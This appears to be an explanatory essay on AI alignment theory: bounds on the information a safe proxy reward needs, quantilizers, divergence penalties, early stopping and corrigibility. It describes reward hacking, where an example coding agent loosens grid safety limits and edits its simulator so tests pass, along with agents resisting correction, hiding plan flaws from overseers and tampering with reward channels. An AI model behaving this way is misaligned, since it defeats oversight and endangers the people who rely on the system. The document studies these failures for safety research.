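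An uninformed reward contains no information about the environment or the true reward either, but the agent that optimises it knows the environment perfectly. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world into whatever happened to score highest. The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true reward from optimising any uninformed reward. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be far below V₀ and close to zero, because nearly all outcomes are worthless to people.

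Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold, V†, between V̄ and V₀. For example, if V₀ were 0.8 and V̄ were 0.001, V† might be 0.5.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes raise both the proxy score and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get a change accepted. The designers could forbid these two tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

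In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later criticised their own use of an unrelated goal as a baseline. Whether the baseline is valid depends on what an agent with such a goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. For instance, an agent that only wanted to keep one lamp switched on might leave everything else alone.

The new definition compares an agent's performance with the value of two courses of events. In the first, nobody deploys the agent. The second is unrelated to what people want and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, such as drawing the state of the world at random at every step. The closer the agent's performance comes to the value of the second, the more catastrophic it counts as. In a small example, the first has a value of 7.8 and the second has a value of 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half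 of the difference.

They illustrate the definition with the computer game Minecraft, where a player might spend years building a city out of blocks. Replacing the city with random blocks would be a catastrophe for that player, but still much better than a city of giant spiders if the player had a phobia of spiders. Cross and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the word "catastrophe" for the worst possible value, here the city of spiders.

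Changing the definition would make little difference to the proof about bits. The proof assumes that every outcome has the same expected reward for anyone without information about r\*. Under this assumption, optimising an unrelated goal is, on average, exactly as good as picking an outcome at random.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 applies when the agent's expected true reward is at least V† and two assumptions hold. First, the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Second, the true reward is independent of what the agent is able to bring about. The theorem then gives this lower bound:

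I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ q) / p.

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. On the right, p is the greatest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's expected attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the agent might face.

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability q:

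D(V† ‖ q) = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)).

Here q, the uninformed baseline, is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best uninformed goal. The added term accounts for the proof counting negative rewards as zero, which can raise the average by at most half a standard deviation.

The number of bits the proxy must contain about the true reward is at least the KL factor, D, divided by the greatest expected attainability of any outcome.

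Suppose you ask a friend to book dinner in an unfamiliar city, and you must write the instructions before anyone knows which restaurants have a free table. You would like only one restaurant in 1,024, so identifying a good one takes ten bits. If each restaurant has a one-in-four chance of a free table, your friend will try four names on average to find one, so you need to list about four good restaurants, which takes 40 bits. The KL factor corresponds to the ten bits needed to identify each good restaurant, and dividing by the attainability, here one in four, accounts for the length of the list. Marklund and colleagues call such a list a contingency plan.

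### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues first prove the result for a toy problem that closely resembles the dinner. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and chance determines whether it is attainable. Policies have a separate, higher chance of being safe, so a random policy can be harmless even though a random goal is not. For example, 90% of policies might be safe although only one outcome in 1,024 is.

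The proof has five steps, which we can follow with the restaurants.

1. Divide the restaurants at random into four groups, then draw one group at random. Only the restaurants in that group have free tables. Each restaurant still has a one-in-four chance.
2. You write your instructions before the draw, so they must determine which restaurant your friend would pick from each group. They contain four choices, although your friend will use only one.
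3. If your instructions contained no information about your tastes, each choice would be good one time in 1,024. Raising that chance to V takes at least D(V ‖ 1/1,024) bits, by a version of the data processing inequality. For V = 0.5, this is about four bits.
4. Your opinion of the restaurants in one group reveals nothing about those in another, so the costs add up. Four groups at four bits each take 16 bits.
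5. Spreading the information unevenly doesn't help. You could make two of the choices certain to be good and leave the other two to chance, but that would take 2 × 10 = 20 bits. The KL divergence is convex, so an even spread always gives the lowest total.

A 50% chance requires four bits, one fewer than half of the ten bits, because you don't have to control which of the choices turn out well.

With L groups, where L = 1/p, and an average chance of success V̂, the last three steps give

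I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(V₁ ‖ V̄) + … + D(V_L ‖ V̄) ≥ L × D(V̂ ‖ V̄).

The general proof doesn't need equal groups. Suppose no outcome has an expected attainability above one in a million. Then the agent's results, averaged over the possible environments, must be spread over at least a million different outcomes. At best, these are the million outcomes that a well-calibrated proxy ranks highest. The agent can average a true reward of 0.5 only if those million outcomes average at least 0.5, even though a typical outcome has a reward near zero. If every reward is an independent draw, the proxy can identify such outcomes only by containing separate information about each one.

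### From half a megabyte to half an exabyte

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the greatest expected attainability is one in a million. If the uninformed baseline is 0.001, the KL factor is

½ log₂(0.5/0.001) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits.

Dividing by one millionth gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, where specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. When the uninformed baseline is tiny, the KL factor is roughly V† times the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. If identifying one takes a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, the KL factor is about 4 × 10¹². With the same attainability of one in a million, the bound is 4 × 10¹⁸ bits, or half an exabyte.

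The table gives the bound in bits for other values, always with a threshold of 0.5.

| Uninformed baseline | KL factor | Attainability 1 in 1,000 | Attainability 1 in a million | Attainability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 740 | 740,000 | 740 million |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 4 million | 4 billion |
| 1 in a million | 9.0 | 9,000 | 9 million | 9 billion |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 499 | 500,000 | 500 million | 500 billion |
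| 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²¹ |

Half a megabyte is well below the 22 million bits in the earlier ledger for a commercial assistant. Half an exabyte is about 44,000 times the information in 30 trillion tokens of training text, at three bits per token. No proxy stored in an existing neural network could contain that much. The theorem's requirement could therefore be modest or impossible, depending on the uninformed baseline and the attainability, and nobody has measured either for a real system. The terabytes and the millions or billions of outcomes are the researchers' guesses.

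Writing out an outcome can take far more bits than identifying a safe one, so a terabyte is the right figure only if almost every bit of the coding agent's future observations has to be correct. Suppose those observations fill a terabyte, but only 1,000 of the bits affect whether people are safe. Fixing those 1,000 bits is enough to identify a safe outcome, and the rest can take any values. The KL factor is then 499 bits instead of four trillion, and the bound at an attainability of one in a million is about 62 megabytes.

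A proxy's performance degrades gradually as it falls short of the bound. In the half-megabyte case, a proxy with one million bits instead of four million can achieve an average true reward of at most 0.165, far above the uninformed baseline of 0.001. The reward is an average over everything the designer might want and every environment the agent might face. If each outcome is worth either 0 or 1, an average of 0.45 counts as catastrophic under a threshold of 0.5, even though 45% of outcomes are perfect.

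Nor does reaching the bound make a proxy safe, because the bits might concern outcomes that the agent would never bring about.

### When outcomes resemble one another

Under the independence assumption, knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you predict the value of any other. In the restaurant example, you would have to list every acceptable place by name. You couldn't write "any quiet Italian restaurant", because liking one wouldn't make you any more likely to like another.

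Real preferences do generalise, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming otherwise is a limitation. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into groups that the agent already knows. Rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the greatest expected attainability of any *group*, meaning the probability that the agent can bring about some outcome in it. Marklund and colleagues regard this as a rough model of similarity and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

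They argue that groups are unlikely to help much. They write that it is natural to expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. If the environment also contains no randomness, a group is exactly as attainable as each of its members. If each member's attainability is one in a million, so is the group's, and the bound doesn't change.

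The restaurant example shows how much the result depends on this step. Suppose a chain has 20 equally good branches, each with a one-in-four chance of a free table. If they all fill up on the same evenings, the chance that any branch has a table is still one in four. If they fill up independently, the chance is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, and your friend needs little more than the name of the chain.

The same calculation can nearly eliminate the bound in the half-megabyte case. If each group contains 1,000 outcomes that are attainable independently of one another, a group's attainability is about one in 1,000, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. With a million outcomes per group, the attainability is 63% and the bound is about six bits.

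There is good reason to doubt that similar outcomes are equally attainable for the energy grid. An outcome includes every message that will ever appear in the logs, and much of this has nothing to do with safety. Two records that differ only in whether an employee's request arrived at 14:03 or 14:04 are equally good, but an agent with no influence over when the employee writes can attain at most one of them. Thousands of such details may make each exact record almost impossible to bring about, while the group of records in which the grid ran safely all year may be easy to attain. This objection is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's formula.

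Describing broad groups also takes bits, however, and Theorem 2 leaves these out because it assumes that the agent already knows the groups. Somebody has to specify what "the grid ran safely" includes, and a loose definition would include the year in which the agent relaxed the safety limits and got lucky. The list of 16 objectives for the delivery vans had the same problem. Even if pretraining supplies the concept of a safely run grid, that information still has to be in the proxy.

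### The limit set by short descriptions

The half-exabyte case also conflicts with the estimates of how long a description of human values needs to be. Marklund and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from a basic property of mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of either quantity:

I(r\*; r̂) ≤ H(r\*).

If a designer sent the agent a complete description of the true reward, the agent could use that reward as its proxy. If the true reward didn't reach the threshold, no proxy would. A safe proxy therefore can't need more bits than a complete description of the true reward.

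If every reward function people might turn out to have fits into 10¹² bytes, the top of Dearnaley's range of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, the entropy of the true reward is at most about 8 × 10¹² bits. The half-exabyte case requires 500,000 times as many bits, so the two figures can't both be right. The half-megabyte case is consistent with the whole range, because its 4 million bits are 1/200 of the lowest figure.

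The conflict comes from the independence assumption. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently, the reward function is like a record of coin tosses, which generally has no description shorter than the list of results. The model allows infinitely many outcomes, and in that case the entropy is infinite. A short description can exist only if the rewards follow a pattern, and then knowing some rewards gives information about others.

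We can also use the limit to see which combinations of numbers are possible when Theorem 2 applies. With a threshold of 0.5 and an entropy of at most 8 × 10¹² bits:

- If the greatest attainability of any group is one in a million, the KL factor is at most 8 million bits. Identifying one safe group then takes at most about 16 million bits, or two megabytes.
- If identifying one safe group takes a terabyte, at least one group must be attainable about half the time.

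A terabyte per safe outcome and a plan with a million entries are therefore incompatible with values that fit into a terabyte.

This argument is only as reliable as the description lengths it uses. Dearnaley meant most of his figures as starting points for further learning, so the limit could be higher than 8 × 10¹² bits. His genome-based bound has gaps, but it would lower the limit to about 80 billion bits, because entropy doesn't depend on computing time.

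A low limit also wouldn't mean that designers could meet it. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues distinguish a designer's uncertainty about the world from what they call specification uncertainty, which remains even when the designer could in principle write everything down. For example, people may recognise a good life but not know which program would recognise it.

That distinction also affects whose prior the entropy is calculated from. In the original model, the true reward is random because the agent doesn't know it. An agent that has read the internet starts with better guesses than one that has read nothing, so the entropy is lower and fewer bits are left to supply. In the later paper, the probabilities express the designer's uncertainty before any work on a specification, because designers choose the agent's initial beliefs and those beliefs are part of what is being evaluated.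 Whatever the agent learned about human values from the internet then counts towards the bits in the proxy. Anyone counting bits has to use one of these conventions throughout, or they will count the training text twice.

### What people want and what is possible

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true reward is independent of the set of results the agent can bring about. This still allows a connection between the true reward and particular policies. For instance, doing nothing can be a good policy because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

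But what people want may also be connected to what is possible. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the world contains information about human preferences. People have shaped its present state, they will keep improving it, and evolution has adapted their desires to it. For example, humans want oxygen, and the Earth has plenty of it, although nobody chose the amount. The paper uses these reasons to explain why the world without an AI is so much better than a random one.

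The same points make it doubtful that what people want is independent of what is possible. If people tend to want what their surroundings can provide, good outcomes are more likely to be attainable than bad ones, so attainability is some evidence that an outcome is good. Theorem 1 then doesn't apply as it stands, and a safe proxy might need fewer bits. But the effect could be small for a very capable agent, because it could also bring about many worlds without breathable air.

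The agent in the theorem is also extreme in that it knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy with the highest proxy score, however strange. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective while people use it, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would behave as if it did. The theorem gives no lower bound for an agent that optimises less thoroughly. In a separate proof, they show that such an agent can improve on the contemporary value with a proxy that contains very little information.

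## Limiting optimisation and adding information later

The proof that a safe objective needs very many bits applies to an agent that maximises its proxy without limit and learns nothing more about what people want. Developers can change both conditions by limiting how hard a system optimises and by continuing to supply information after it starts work.

### A little pressure on a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 3, that even a very poor proxy can be useful to an agent that optimises it gently. The agent starts from P₀, which gives equal probability to all the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then chooses the distribution P over policies that maximises

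λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The second term penalises the agent for moving away from P₀. The optimisation pressure, λ, sets how much weight the proxy reward gets relative to that penalty. In the solution, each policy's probability is proportional to P₀(π) × e^(λf(π)), where f(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward.

According to the theorem, for any positive budget of bits, some proxy within that budget, combined with some pressure above zero, beats the contemporary value, V₀, which is the best that an uninformed policy can achieve. The one condition is that the policies in P₀, which look equally good in advance, must have some chance of differing in the true environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to choose between.

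Suppose one policy in a million exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it has a true value of 0 but a proxy score of 1. Half of the rest have a true value of 0.8 and half have 0.6, and the proxy scores them correctly. The formula then gives these averages.

| Pressure λ | Departure from P₀ | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.9 bits | 0.80 | 0.80 |
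| 40 | 1.1 bits | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 4.8 bits | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 18.6 bits | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Optimisation pressure between 20 and 40 gives nearly all the benefit, while a pressure of 80 gives very bad results. But a developer sees only the proxy score, which never falls as the pressure increases.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the right pressure or how much the agent gains. The proof builds a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number, η, and adding random noise. As the pressure rises from zero, the true value initially grows at a rate of η times its average variance among the policies in P₀. This rate is positive, so some small pressure must help, but the improvement may be tiny. For example, suppose P₀ contains two policies whose true values are each independently 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability. With η = 0.1, the proxy carries less than 0.0002 bits, and even unlimited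 pressure raises the average true value by only about 0.0006.

The theorem also guarantees only that *some* proxy helps. A proxy that reverses the true reward makes the result worse at any pressure.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a form of limited optimisation that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%.

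The quantilizer takes only actions in the top 1%, each with 100 times its probability under the trusted distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, even if the utility function gives harm no weight. The two distributions differ by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

If the trusted distribution leads to a catastrophe once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten million. The catastrophe starts out about 30 bits rare, and 6.6 bits of optimisation leave it at least 23 bits rare. This limit holds without anyone having to describe the catastrophe. MIRI gives the example of an AI that reduces cancer rates by making more people die of another disease. People almost never do this, so a quantilizer based on human actions would rarely do it either.

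The information about what to avoid comes from the trusted distribution, which people or training data still have to supply. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the important result is that quantilizing is the best choice when it's easy to specify a policy known to be safe, but nothing is known about the harm except that it is never negative. Like choosing randomly from the top 1%, picking the best of 100 random actions makes no action more than 100 times as likely. But if utility is normally distributed, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for a random choice from the top 1%.

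Sampling from a smaller fraction isn't always better. Suppose the trusted distribution has an average hidden harm of 0.01 standard deviations of the utility the agent can see. The guaranteed result is the average gain in utility minus the greatest possible harm.

| Fraction sampled | Bits | Average gain | Greatest expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.3 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
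| Top 3% | 5.1 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| Top 1% | 6.6 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Each extra bit of selection doubles the possible harm but adds less and less utility. Choosing the best fraction therefore requires estimating how much hidden harm the trusted distribution causes.

Taylor also shows that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. An agent that samples from the top 1% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely, a departure of 66 bits. Sampling from the top 1% of complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 100, but requires a trusted distribution over complete plans. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter.

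### Which departures to penalise

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the model they started from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes staying close to a familiar policy as appealing and popular, but as a limit on how much reinforcement learning can achieve. A KL penalty is also a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer because it limits the average departure from the starting model, not the largest one.

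Suppose the original model causes a disaster one time in a million. We compare three limits on how far the trained model may move from the original, each just loose enough to allow a choice from the top 1%. Chi-squared divergence (χ²) is another measure of the distance between distributions. We calculate it by dividing each option's new probability by its old one, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over the old distribution.

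| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any option's probability | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1 in 100 |
| KL divergence | 6.6 bits | 38 in 100 |

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Under the earlier 1/x³ rule, an error above a million points has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. If a trained model produces such an answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 1,500 points, but its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.06 bits. If the errors are independent of true value, the answers are no better than before. A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because even rarer and larger errors can raise the score without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero.

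The chi-squared divergence of the same model is about 10¹², because squaring heavily weights options that become vastly more likely. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested, so this failure is possible for those models, but nobody has observed it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. A short calculation shows why. Scale the proxy and the true value so that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the original policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy is then ρ times the true value plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true value. A departure of χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ². If the average proxy score rises by G, the true value must therefore rise by at least

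(G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

If the correlation is 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed, sampling from the top 10% gives G = 1.75 and χ² = 9, and the bound guarantees an improvement of about 0.5. Sampling from the top 1% gives G = 2.67 and χ² = 99, which is too large a χ² for the bound to guarantee any improvement. The real improvement may be much larger in both cases, because the bound allows for the worst possible error with that correlation.

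Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares how often two policies end up in each situation. The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies would take in the same situation. An agent running a power grid might copy human operators in 9,999 actions out of 10,000 but use the remaining one to disable an alarm. Its actions would hardly differ from the operators' actions, but from then on it would be in a situation that human operators almost never reach.

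In experiments on several standard examples of reward hacking, comparing situations gave a higher true reward than comparing actions in every environment. The chi-squared version often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The method trains a separate network to estimate the divergence, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Stopping early

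Developers can also stop training before further optimisation of the proxy worsens performance on the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues found in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that optimising an imperfect proxy past some point often lowered true reward in a wide range of environments. They give a geometric explanation for this decline and use it to derive a stopping method that provably avoids it.

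We can picture each objective as an arrow pointing toward better outcomes. A small change helps if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the true objective's arrow. If the true arrow is at most 45 degrees from the proxy's, any small change less than 45 degrees from the proxy's arrow is sure to help. The agent should stop once the proxy can improve only through changes 45 degrees or more from its arrow.

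In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender example, the true objective counts revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, so their arrows are 45 degrees apart. The system first uses spare resources to raise revenue and engagement, then starts to sacrifice diversity and well-being. The rule stops it when all four attributes equal 5, where true utility reaches its maximum of 20.

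The rule needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective, which the designers would have to estimate. The recommender would stop at a true utility of about 19.5 if they assumed 60 degrees, and 19.3 if they assumed 30. Both results are close to the maximum, but a wrong estimate could lose far more utility in a system where true utility falls sharply after its peak. For designers who are uncertain about the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training method that maximises the worst-case reward.

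### Supplying bits when they are needed

Marklund and colleagues think fixing the proxy in advance is clearly not the best approach. They suggest that a designer could correct the agent after seeing how it acts, or that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants.

In the restaurant example, your instructions took about 40 bits when you had to write them in advance. If your friend calls you once it's known which restaurants have a free table, you only have to identify a good one among those, which takes ten bits.

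The same change removes the division by attainability in Marklund and colleagues' toy problem. In the half-megabyte case, the designer had to supply about 4 million bits in advance to cover a million possible situations. A designer who waits to see which situation occurs supplies only about four bits for it. If the agent needs help in 1,000 situations over its lifetime, the total is about 4,000 bits, because the designer supplies nothing for situations that never occur.

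But supplying a few bits can still take a lot of work. If one outcome in 1,000 is good and the agent proposes outcomes at random, a person will reject about 999 proposals for each one they accept. Each verdict provides about 0.01 bits on average, yet the person may have to read a long plan to reach it. A better initial proxy would make each verdict more informative. If half of the proposals were good, each verdict would provide one bit, and the person would need to check two proposals on average to find a good one.

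An agent also has to know when to ask people before acting. Suppose an action gains one point if people would approve of it and loses 100 if they wouldn't, and asking first costs 0.1 points. An agent that is 95% sure of approval expects −4.05 points from acting and 0.85 from asking, so it asks. Once it is more than 99.9% sure, it acts without asking. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but it doesn't protect against errors the agent doesn't suspect. The spike in Cross and colleagues' model is such an error, because the agent is certain that the worst outcome is the best.

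Correction can also come too late. If a recommender shows too many angry posts, its developers can change its objective the next day, but changing a system's objective after it has caused a catastrophic blackout doesn't undo the harm.

### Whether the agent accepts correction

An agent that maximises a fixed proxy has a reason to resist correction. If its current plan scores 100 on the proxy and the plan it would follow after a correction scores 60, it gains 40 points by avoiding the correction. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* cites a similar result: any behaviour that makes maximum long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent, including threats from humans.

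An agent may welcome correction if it treats the correction as evidence about its true objective. The off-switch game is a standard model of this. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and a person knows its value and can stop it. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 0.5, because the person allows the action only if it is worth 1.

The advantage disappears if the agent is sure of the action's value and doubts the person's judgement. If it is certain that the action is worth 1 and expects the person to stop good actions by mistake 10% of the time, letting the person decide is worth 0.9, while acting at once is worth 1. An agent that is confident in a wrong objective it has learned will therefore have little reason to accept correction. Developers could instead train it to accept correction regardless of what it expects to gain, but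 they would have to specify that disposition too, and it may also be slightly wrong.

Correction also depends on feedback that the agent has not manipulated. If an agent can make people approve of any plan, for example by leaving the plan's flaws out of its summaries, their approval provides zero bits of information about whether the plan is good, no matter how many times they give it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to this problem. Suppose one state in 100 is corrupt and shows the agent a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. A maximiser may settle in one of these corrupt states. A quantiliser picks at random from all the states that show a reward of at least 0.9. If a tenth of all states meet this threshold, at most one in ten of them is corrupt, so the quantiliser's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

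The guarantee can be much weaker for an agent that has to spend time travelling between good states. It also requires corrupt states to be rare. The paper suggests that ways of tampering with the reward may be rare, because overriding sensors may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. A random choice is unlikely to include such a sequence, but an agent that searches for the highest reward might well find it.

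### Whether useful AI has to maximise

These limits would matter little if every useful AI eventually became an unlimited maximiser. One argument for expecting this is that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited. Such an agent will pay a little for each exchange and end up where it started, with less money. Capable agents should get rid of exploitable preferences, and an agent without them behaves as if it maximised some utility function.

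The usual reply is that this conclusion rules out very little. A utility function can assign value to actions as well as results, so an agent that refuses to lie can be a consistent maximiser. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a function that rewards twitching. The argument about exploitation therefore doesn't show that an AI will want ever more resources or care about the distant future.

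People who expect dangerous maximisers can accept this and argue instead from what makes agents useful. We build agents because we know what result we want but not how to get it. Training that rewards difficult long-term results will favour systems that find ways around obstacles, including obstacles nobody foresaw. A modest goal may not remove the danger, because an agent built to make only a trillion paperclips might still disable anyone who could switch it off before it finishes.

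The opposing view is that an agent can be very capable within narrow limits. Chess programs play far better than any human, yet they consider only legal moves and don't hack the opponent's computer. Businesses also have reason to prefer limited agents, because an agent that pursues a result by any means could destroy their data or break the law. This argument is most convincing for tasks with clear boundaries, and less so for tasks like running a company for several years, which have no equivalent of a list of legal moves.

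*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* questions whether any objective function could adequately make a generally intelligent AI behave morally, and argues for designs that avoid utility functions altogether. Quantilizers, by contrast, still use one to rank actions. The reply on Forethought's newsletter describes a more conventional option, a risk-averse AI that values each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI still maximises expected utility but, like the AI with satiable values, has less reason to gamble on taking control.

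Today's language models often follow the intent of an instruction without pursuing it to extremes, which shows that a system can be useful without being an unlimited maximiser. This doesn't settle the dispute, because those who expect maximisers say their argument is about future systems that can pursue long-term goals better than people can.

Even if an AI can be useful without maximising, developers may be tempted to remove the limits on optimisation. If proxy scores are normally distributed, options in the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a billion options averages 6.1. Removing the limit therefore produces a much higher proxy score, and customers may see that improvement long before anyone notices harm that the proxy doesn't measure.
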